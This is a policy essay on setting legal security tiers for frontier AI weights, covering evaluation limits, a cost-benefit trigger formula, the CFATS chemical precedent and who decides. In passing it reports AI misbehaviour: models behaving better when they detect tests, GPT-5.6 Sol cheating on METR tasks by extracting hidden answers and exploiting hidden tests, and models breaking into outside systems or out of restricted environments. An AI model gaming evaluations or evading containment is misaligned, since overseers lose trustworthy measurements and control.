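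Some models can also tell a test from real use. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models were increasingly aware of being tested and misbehaved less when they were aware. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, along with reasoning about the test environment. If a model can behave better because it recognises a test, it could in principle also score lower for the same reason, and an examiner who saw only the low score could not tell whether the model lacked the capability.

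METR worries that later models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to avoid detection, and outsiders could not check this without deep access to the developer's internal systems. The examiners whom the American policy framework would place inside companies might have that access, but a laboratory that receives a finished model for a few weeks before release would not.

### Three scores for one model

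METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how it is scored. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR used the results to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software.

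| How METR treats a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from that February, and below Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos. The highest is more than 20 times as large. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so the interval extends to more than a year of continuous work.

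The right convention depends on what the tier is for. A model that finds the answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can do the programming, so METR's standard method makes sense for a threshold about automating AI research. But the model has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, which is the ability a cyber threshold is about. An agency that used one horizon figure for both decisions would misread the evidence for one of them.

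METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment is reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the company whose obligations depend on the answer. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

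### Abilities that help less than the tests suggest

In biology the available tests may err in the other direction. Leading models beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, but the thresholds ask whether a model helps someone to make a weapon, and a person with good advice may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teaching beyond safety and a short course on using chatbots.

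All the participants could search the internet. A randomly chosen group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. The tasks used a harmless virus and represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This difference means little because two more successes in the chatbot group would have reversed it. The chatbots seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a chatbot made success on a typical task about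 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

Part of the explanation is that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices could not recognise the mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. People who used the chatbots more did no better at growing cells.

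A regulator who had relied on the written tests would probably have concluded that these models gave novices substantial help and needed SL3. The trial suggests that the help was modest, but it would not have settled which tier the models belonged in either. The team had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to finish, and chose the number of participants on that basis. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a statute drew the line at doubling a novice's chances, these results would be consistent with a model on either side of it.

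Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial did not include specialised tools, and by the time they published, newer systems such as Biomni Lab made far fewer of the sequence errors that had held the novices back. A terrorist group might also include a trained biologist who could judge which suggestions to ignore. Unlike the participants, however, a real group would have to find materials and set up a laboratory.

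The trial ended in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026. Two of the companies released new models before the sessions finished, and the researchers added those models partway through. A test this careful can be used to correct a model's security level later, but it is too slow to set a new model's initial level.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

One of the models in the trial was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, in May 2025, as its first under ASL-3. Anthropic wrote at the time that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. Its policy required them if a model had reached the capability threshold or if the company had not yet shown that the model was far enough below it. Opus 4 met the second condition. Anthropic released the closely related Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

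The company could be this cautious because it had prepared. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but the company had begun work on the standard because it expected a coming model to be more likely to need it.

Anthropic may have assigned Opus 4 a higher security level than it needed. The trial gives some support to that view, but its participants could choose among several companies' models, so it did not measure what Opus 4 could do alone. The policy accepted this kind of mistake in advance, because it requires the developer to apply the higher level when a test cannot show whether a model has crossed the threshold.

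A statute could require the higher security level unless the developer shows that its model is well below the capability threshold. A developer that did no testing would then get the higher level, which would weaken the objection that capability tiers reward companies for not looking for dangerous abilities. A developer could still test feebly and present the low score as proof, so the agency would have to judge how well the tests drew out the model's abilities as well as the result.

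Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, placed models past CB-1, the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not past CB-2, the threshold for help with new ones. CB-2 is likely harder to judge. A trial can compare novices with and without a chatbot, but measuring how much a model helps a skilled team invent something would take scarce experts, much more time and a safe substitute for the weapon. Rewording a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in May, can also move an unchanged model across it.

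### Deciding without a firm finding

An agency that cannot be sure about a model can still compare what each mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that the model is past the threshold, q the amount by which the higher security level would cut the probability of theft, L the loss that a theft would cause if the model is past the threshold, and C the extra cost of the higher level. The agency should require the higher level when

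p × q × L > C

The left side is the loss the extra security is expected to prevent. It is a product because the security prevents a loss only if the model is dangerous and a thief would otherwise have stolen it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency puts the probability p that a model is past the threshold at 0.2. The higher security level would cut the probability of theft from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, a reduction q of 0.1. Theft of a model past the threshold would cause harm L of $100 billion, and the extra security would have a cost C of $1 billion. The expected saving is p × q × L, or $2 billion, which is twice the cost. The saving equals the cost when p is C / (q × L), or 0.1, so with these numbers the agency should require the higher level for any model with more than a one in ten chance of being past the threshold.

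An agency that follows this rule will often, and rightly, put models in a higher tier than they need. If it assessed 100 models that each had a 12 per cent chance of being past the threshold, it would put all 100 in the higher tier, and about 88 would turn out not to need it. Under these numbers the rule would still save money overall, though critics could count those 88 as failures of measurement.

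The rule also shows how good a test must be before a low score should change the decision. Suppose the agency's estimate before testing is still the invented p of 0.2, and the test wrongly flags one in ten models that are below the threshold. If the test catches 70 per cent of the models that are past the threshold, a low score reduces p to about 0.08, and the agency can leave the model in the lower tier. If weak elicitation causes the test to catch only half of them, a low score reduces p only to about 0.12, which is above the break-even point, so the model should still go into the higher tier.

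The formula makes several simplifications. It assumes that danger jumps at the threshold, although a model just below it is nearly as dangerous as one just above. It assigns no value to protecting models below the threshold, although a rival company or state might steal those too. It compares only two choices and ignores the option of improving the test, which might be the best use of the next million dollars. It also counts a $100 billion disaster as a hundred times worse than a guaranteed $1 billion cost, whereas most governments would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe.

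The inputs are also very uncertain. L could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Experts disagree about how well any defence works against a state, so q is little better than a guess for the highest security levels. If the extra security cut the probability of theft by only two percentage points, because a determined intelligence agency would usually steal the weights anyway, the break-even p in the example would rise from 0.1 to 0.5.

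The calculation also counts savings to society as a whole. A developer that expected to bear only 1 per cent of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, would expect to save $20 million by spending $1 billion on the higher security level, so it would choose the lower one. This difference between society's saving and the developer's is a reason for a legal requirement even when the measurements are poor.

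### What happened with chemical plants

The United States has already tried to sort thousands of dangerous sites into security tiers. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2007, a site that held enough of any of 322 listed chemicals had to report its stocks. The department used these reports and a computer model to estimate the risk from an attack, then placed high-risk sites in one of four tiers. Around 90 per cent of the sites with a final tier were placed there because someone might steal their chemicals, so the programme is a closer parallel to weight security than most safety rules are. But chemicals are much easier to measure than an AI model's abilities.

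The department still assigned many sites to the wrong tier. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, reports that contractors told managers in February 2011 that the model contained incorrect data about some chemical releases. When officials corrected the data that June, about 250 sites moved to a lower tier, and about 100 of those later left the programme. In October 2012 officials found that the model had also ignored population density for about 150 sites outside the continental United States, but they did not expect correcting this to change any site's tier.

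The model's design had more serious faults. The regulation required the department to consider the likelihood of attack and each site's vulnerability, but the model ignored likelihood for all sites tiered because of theft risk and treated every site as equally vulnerable. Officials had asked owners about their security but did not use the answers because they found that owners tended to overstate or understate how secure their sites were. An AI agency that relied on developers' own test reports could expect similar inaccuracies.

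GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) examined one of the figures that the department did use, the distance a dangerous cloud could spread, which sites with toxic chemicals had to report. The auditors recalculated the distance for a random sample and estimated that at least 44 per cent of such sites, more than 2,700, had reported it wrongly, and that at least 1,200 had understated it. One site with more than 200,000 pounds of ammonia had reported 0.9 miles when the correct figure was at least 2.4. Some companies may have made honest mistakes, because the Environmental Protection Agency let them count walls and drains that would contain a spill, while the security programme did not.

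Officials checked the distance only for sites they had already rated high-risk, so a site that got a low rating by understating the danger escaped the check that would have exposed the mistake. Probably far fewer ratings than distances were wrong, since other factors also affected the rating. GAO estimated that the department might have miscategorised 85 high-risk sites, and possibly as many as 543, but it was extrapolating from a single case in its sample. To avoid the same gap, an agency testing AI models should retest some of those that score low, because otherwise nobody looks at them again.

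The department did fix much of this. By the time of GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), it calculated the distances itself, and staff checked nearly every submission by hand and rejected 1,956 of them in about 16 months. It had also commissioned an outside review of its method and added economic damage and better estimates of threat and vulnerability to the model. It then reassessed 29,195 sites and rated 3,500 as high-risk.

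The new method moved many sites to a different tier. Chemical Facility Security News (2017), a trade blog, reported officials' figures for 8,000 new submissions. About 51 per cent of the sites had changed tier, 35 per cent had stayed in the same one, 5 per cent had entered the programme and 5 per cent had left it. A site's tier had therefore depended heavily on how officials chose to calculate it. The figures are not an error rate for the old method, because the new one counted different things and some sites' stocks had presumably changed.

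The contractors raised the alarm in 2011, but the new tiering method did not arrive until October 2016, nine years into the programme. Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had inherited it, can no longer enforce the rules, according to CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Tiering Methodology*. A chemical plant would still be standing when its tier was corrected, but an AI developer would have replaced its model several times by then.

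### Tiers that go out of date

Even a correctly assigned security level soon becomes outdated, because other developers publish the weights of models with the same capabilities. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general capability. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If that lag holds, SL4 would protect a new capability for only about four months before an open-weight model matched it.

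General ability is the wrong measure for assigning a security level, though, and the gap between open and closed models looks wider in at least one relevant field, cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, when the strongest open model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten. Lyptus's figure was 5.7 months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public with private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also held for Epoch AI's index of general ability, the four-month gap there would be nearly eight months.

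These months still have value. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities spread without safeguards. Half a year is enough to find and repair many software flaws. It may help much less against a pathogen, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. If stolen weights are published, defenders lose all of this preparation time.

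The decision rule can account for the lag through L, the loss from a theft. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the $100 billion of harm would build up evenly over two years if nobody else had a comparable model. If an equally capable open model appears after six months, the theft adds only the first $25 billion, and the break-even p rises from 0.1 to 0.4. An agency that put p at 0.2 would now leave the model in the lower tier. The shorter period would not reduce the $1 billion cost by much, because most of it would go on equipment and construction at the start.

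An agency would therefore need a way to lower a tier, as the EU's Code of Practice does by exempting models weaker than a published one, and a regular date to review it. Under CFATS, sites in the top two tiers had to report again every two years, which would be far too slow here. Testers would also have to give the open model the same token budget and tools as the closed one. Otherwise the open model would look weaker than it is, and the law would keep requiring expensive protection for an ability that was already public.

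## Can the protection be in place before the capability appears?

After a model is assigned to the right tier, the developer still has to put the required security in place. This takes months for SL3 and probably years for SL5, and a thief can steal the weights in the meantime.

### Why a duty that starts at release comes too late

A developer saves checkpoints throughout training, partly to avoid losing weeks of work to a hardware failure. Each is a complete set of weights that a thief can run or train further. An early checkpoint may be harmless and still be worth stealing, because much of the expensive computation is already done. In Epoch AI's example of a model that cost $200 million to pre-train, a thief who took the weights before post-training would have avoided about 99 per cent of the training cost.

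A model also keeps changing between tests. Some abilities appear late, during reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens behaviour that scores well. With further training, a checkpoint that tested as harmless in March can become dangerous by May.

Employees then use the model before customers do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes research in sealed environments, then internal use by staff for practical work, and finally release, with a safety review before each move. Internal use is likely to put copies of the weights on more machines and give more people a path to them. A law that required strong security only at release would help against dishonest customers but would not protect the weights from theft in the months before.

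### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. Six months later, on 7 August, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on expert judgment and evaluations run over the previous few days.

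OpenAI was then adding stricter controls for its more capable models, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. But Astra's weights already existed, and OpenAI strengthened their protection only after the tests gave a worrying result. It has not published how well it protected them before.

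By 18 August OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs to the new standard. It wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity being monitored. Some of the delay instead came from a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models, which the company imposed after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

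OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. When tested on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, it also found and used two others that nobody had reported.

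OpenAI acted on a warning 25 days before it was sure, which is the behaviour a good law would require. But the restart came three weeks after the warning, and RAND allows at least six months to reach SL3. OpenAI may have had most of the defences already, or its new measures may have been narrower than a full security level. Many of the new measures isolate a model so that it can't attack other systems, which only partly protects against theft by people. The episode therefore can't be used to estimate how long SL4 would take.

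It does give an estimate of how much warning a developer gets. If OpenAI had treated the High finding in February as the signal to prepare for Critical, it would have had six months. That is enough time to reach SL3 by RAND's shortest estimate, but not enough to reach any higher level.

### Two checkpoints of one model

AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, the earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack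 on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model, including the earlier checkpoint, had done before.

With only ten attempts, a gap as large as the one between three and six successes would appear by chance more than a third of the time even if the two checkpoints were equally able. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) provides better evidence that the difference is real. It combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, on which an early version of Mythos scored very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April scored much higher. Some public arguments over whether Mythos was a big advance came from people comparing different versions.

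AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so neither result shows that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company. The change between checkpoints matters more for a legal tier. Under the invented statute, which sets the pass mark at half the attempts, the earlier checkpoint would have stayed in the lower tier and the newer one would have moved up. An agency that tested the model once, under its product name, would have set the wrong level for the version people used.

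### What a developer must plan years ahead

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of SL5 that take longest to prepare. The team wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 whose technical group includes security engineers from AI companies. The draft's 43 controls adapt the NIST catalogue that RAND used for its 262 controls at SL3. The draft has fewer controls because it covers only measures with long lead times. A complete SL5 list would also include most of the controls in existing government standards for high-security systems.

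Construction is one source of delay. Every machine that can reach the protected information must be in a room built to the rules for American intelligence facilities, with an unbroken shell of walls, floor and ceiling, shielding against stray radio signals, and interlocking doors at each entrance. Windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. The machines that handle the weights directly sit in separate "weight enclaves", each of which must fit inside a single facility. As at SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, so large transfers between sites must be made on encrypted drives.

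Thiergart and colleagues concede that this last rule may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A developer that had already spread its training over distant data centres might be unable to bring them up to SL5 by adding equipment, and might have to build somewhere else.

The chips are harder still, because the developer doesn't make them. Each chip must check the code it runs, keep the host computer out of its memory, encrypt what it sends to other chips and resist physical tampering. Engineers have to design these features in before production starts, so a developer must negotiate with its supplier while the chip is being designed. The draft finds gaps in current products. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and the makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks. Even a well-funded developer probably couldn't have bought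 a compliant system in early 2026.

Companies may also need outside help to vet staff. The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Applicants fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and for the top two levels the company also interviews people who know them. Thiergart and colleagues still consider private vetting inherently limited and suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. If a statute required SL5 without giving companies access to government vetting, they might be unable to comply.

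The task force aims to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. Its main example of a company that would need this is one close to fully automating AI research. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated researchers by 2028, so even on the task force's schedule, the protection could arrive a year after the model that needs it. Because the draft is a first version and its writers exist to promote this work, it would be worth getting a second opinion on the dates. The point about chips is hard to dispute, though, since nobody can add a circuit to a chip after it is made.

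### How early the trigger must be

If the upgrade takes longer than the final warning, the law has to start it at a lower level of ability. Simple arithmetic shows how much lower. Suppose that the ability testers measure, such as the length of hacking task a model can complete, doubles every d months, and that the security upgrade takes T months. If the developer starts when the ability stands at A, then by the time it finishes the ability has grown to

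A × 2^(T/d)

The upgrade is ready in time only if this is no higher than H, the threshold at which the model becomes dangerous. The trigger must therefore sit no higher than

H / 2^(T/d)

AISI calculated from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks has doubled about every four months since late 2024. At that rate, the time horizon doubles three times during a 12-month upgrade, so the upgrade should be triggered at one eighth of the threshold. A 24-month upgrade spans six doublings, so its trigger should be one sixty-fourth of the threshold.

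The table applies the formula to the eight-hour cyber threshold from the earlier example. It includes two AISI estimates for cyber tasks, with doubling times of eight months (estimated in November 2025) and 4.7 months (estimated in February 2026).

| Length of the upgrade | Trigger if ability doubles every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.8 hours |
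| 12 months | 2.8 hours | 1.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 24 months | 1 hour | 14 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, could reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That model would already have triggered a 24-month upgrade at either of the faster rates. Nearly all leading developers cross a trigger that low, so a rule meant to depend on capability works much like a fixed minimum for large companies.

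The formula works only if testers notice the crossing at once. If they check every three months, a model may pass the trigger the day after a test, so drafters should add three months to T. With a 12-month upgrade and a four-month doubling time, the trigger then falls from one eighth of the threshold to about one thirteenth.

Drafters can also shorten T. Under the task force's plan, the buildings, chips and vetted staff would already exist, and only the six months of activation would follow the trigger. The trigger could then be set at about a third of the threshold instead of one sixty-fourth. A statute could likewise require large developers to prepare the slow parts regardless of test results, and to activate the rest when a model reaches the trigger.

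### Why the trend may not hold

AISI warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a "fixed law", and its estimates have already changed. A regulator who used AISI's November 2025 estimate to set a trigger for a 12-month upgrade would have chosen 2.8 hours. Three months later, the same method gave 1.4 hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster rate or an isolated jump.

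There is little data at the level that matters most. AISI's set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the limit of the model's ability. This favors early triggers, because testers can measure the ability to do one-hour tasks much more reliably than an ability at the limit of their tests.

A trend fitted to several companies' best models also hides how unevenly a single company advances. Epoch AI put the April version of Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval from three to 13 months. Allowing for a seven-month jump on top of a 12-month upgrade would lower the trigger from one eighth of the threshold to about one twenty-seventh. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's index doesn't measure ability in hours.

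Progress could also slow down. If ability went back to doubling every eight months, a trigger at one eighth would give 24 months' notice. A 12-month upgrade would then be ready a year early, and the developer would pay for a year of expensive security before it was needed. If ability doubled every three months, the same trigger would give nine months' notice. The weights of a dangerous model would then be under-protected for three months, and a theft in that time could not be undone. A legislature that is unsure of the rate should therefore assume a fast one, unless the extra security would cost so much that it drove smaller developers out.

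Task length is also only a stand-in for the thresholds in companies' policies. OpenAI based its Critical finding for Astra largely on whether experts could get working attacks against a real browser and operating system, and a time horizon does not show when a model will first make that possible. This limitation and the errors in ordinary testing are reasons to use the formula to set a rough margin, not an exact date.

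### When the legal duty should begin

A law can avoid forecasting capabilities by requiring security before training, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done. This works for buildings and staff vetting, which take a long time. It works less well for chips, because requiring hardware that suppliers do not yet sell would prohibit training. Legislators could instead require developers to include the security features in their next chip contracts.

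Tests at set checkpoints would catch abilities that appear midway through training. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life at "trigger points", which each developer may define by time, computation, stage of development or the number of people with access, and must justify. A statute could fix some of these points, such as the end of pre-training and every further month of reinforcement learning. Even frequent tests reveal only abilities that the model already has, so they leave time to upgrade security only if the law requires the upgrade to begin at a capability level well below the danger threshold.

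The EU's code also relies on forecasts. A signatory must estimate when it will have a model in a higher tier than its current models, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. Under Measure 4.2 it must act when a risk is unacceptable, and also when the risk is "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable".

This clause would probably have applied to Astra on 7 August, before OpenAI was certain. It may not make companies start long upgrades early enough, since the code doesn't define "soon". A company that reads "soon" as a few weeks has no duty to begin a 12-month upgrade. The code also calls for signatories to review, at least once a year, whether their framework will suit the models they expect over the next 12 months. That period matches RAND's longest estimate for SL3 but is much shorter than the years that SL5 needs.

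Companies also write the forecasts themselves, and a later date postpones their costs. The European Commission's AI Office, which receives each framework unredacted, could compare past forecasts with what happened and distrust companies whose forecast dates are always too late. It has had little time to do so, because the Commission's powers to enforce the rules behind the code began only on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). An agency could also publish its own forecast and tie the duty to that, which would remove the company's incentive to predict a late date. But public bodies can be surprised too, as AISI's revision from eight months to 4.7 shows.

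Halting until protection is ready works even when every forecast fails. OpenAI has done this more than once. In September, it halted training of its strongest models because a configuration error had given a research model limited internet access. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

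These pauses lasted weeks. A developer that needed to build a new facility or wait for new chips would have to pause for a year or more, and both the company and its government would be under great pressure to waive the rule, especially if a foreign rival kept training. Pausing also only prevents the model from becoming more dangerous, while the latest checkpoint stays on the same servers behind the same defences. The rule must therefore require that checkpoint to be stored on an isolated network, as the invented statute did, and the developer must have that network ready in advance.

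Each remedy suits a different part of the problem. A law could base the requirements for buildings, vetting and chip contracts on a company's size, start the remaining work at an early capability trigger, and reserve the halt for models that arrive earlier than forecast. The early trigger would have to be much lower than the levels in today's company policies. If the High finding in February had started a 12-month upgrade, OpenAI would have finished in February 2027, and the halt that began with Astra in August would have had to last about six months.

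## Who should decide which level applies?

A finding that a model has crossed a threshold can stop its training for months, so whoever makes the finding has a lot of power over the developer. Five kinds of body could make it: the developer, an outside evaluator that the developer pays, a civilian agency, an intelligence agency or a court. No country has yet run legal security tiers for AI, so the table's entries on likely errors are judgments about incentives.

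| Decider | Access to the model | Expertise | Likely error | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete, from the first checkpoint | Best on the model, weak on foreign spies | Too low when the higher level is not ready | Days | None for outsiders |
| Paid evaluator | Whatever the contract or law allows | Strong on testing | Too low if the client can replace it | Weeks | A second evaluator, or the agency |
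| Civilian agency | Whatever the law compels | Thin at first | Either way, depending on politics | Days by letter, months by regulation | The agency, then a court |
| Intelligence agency | Whatever the law compels or the developer offers | Best on attackers and hacking | Too high, since others pay for the security | Weeks | Difficult, because the evidence is secret |
| Court | Only what the two sides file | None of its own | Too low, if it demands firm proof | Days for an emergency order, often years for a full case | A higher court |

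### Inside the company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or their appointee decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model needed the next standard, after seeking internal and external comments. People outside the companies cannot appeal these decisions.

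Companies can decide quickly, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. They sometimes choose the higher level even when the evidence for it is weak, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic already had the protections ready. Companies are most tempted to judge a model harmless when the protections for the next level would take a year to build and a rival is close behind.

### Embedded evaluators

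In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match him, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic says it is giving a team from METR "employee-like access".

Evaluators might get the kind of access METR (2025) had when it reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. The company shared unredacted internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. METR tried to mark each conclusion that rested on evidence its readers could not see. An embedded team could also watch how hard the company tries to bring out a model's abilities, which it could not judge from a final score.

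The pledges cover access but leave the decision with the company. An evaluator who thinks a model needs SL4 can object, and can publish the objection if the agreement allows it, but the chief executive can still choose SL3. Because the pledges are voluntary, a company could end the arrangement.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who funds it. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If the money doesn't come from the companies METR tests, it should make it easier for METR to publish unwelcome results. METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If evaluators can copy a model's weights, a thief could steal the weights from them instead of from the developer, so the law should hold evaluators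 to the same security level.

### The European Commission

The European Commission already decides which models carry extra legal duties, starting from the compute threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject the argument if the developer does not support it well enough.

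The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, listed in an annex, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach in the European market. Reach matters for harm done through a product, but it is a weak indicator of how much a thief would want the weights.

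Six months after a designation, a developer with new and objective reasons can ask the Commission to reassess the model. It can ask again six months after a refusal. It can also sue in the EU's courts, though a lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision.

Under these articles the Commission decides whether the extra duties, including "adequate" cybersecurity, apply, but it does not choose a security level. A model that barely crosses the threshold falls in the same class as one that can break into hardened systems. The developer decides how strong its protection should be, though if it has signed the Code of Practice, it must protect against at least the minimum attacker the Code sets.

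### Civilian agencies in American bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the US House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write regulations that set "capability or other thresholds" for models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and to designate the models and developers above them. The bill's duties would also apply to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model past a threshold.

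Designated developers would have to report certain events but would not have to meet any particular level of protection. They would have seven days to tell the department about listed events, including a theft of weights or an attempt with a credible prospect of success. They would also have to report abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. Unlike the duty in California's SB 53, this one would apply even if no one had been hurt. The penalty would be up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and the developer could ask for a hearing first.

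To encourage candour, the bill bars governments from using a developer's reports to regulate it or take enforcement action against it. So the agency might have to establish independently what a model can do, even though the developer's own account would be the best evidence for assigning a higher security level. The bill makes an exception for preventing risks to national security or public safety, but a court would have to decide whether assigning a security level fits within it.

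Moran's bill has no procedure for a developer to contest a designation or get a model removed from the list. A developer could presumably challenge the regulations under general administrative law. Regulations take months to write, so an agency could use them to set the thresholds but would need a faster process to assign each new model to a level.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would give the job to the Energy Department, whose laboratories have expertise in weapons. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit the models for testing before release and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The department could propose a different definition of the models covered, but both houses of Congress would have to approve it. This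 requirement would protect companies against a hostile agency but make the threshold slow to change.

### The NSA's secret threshold

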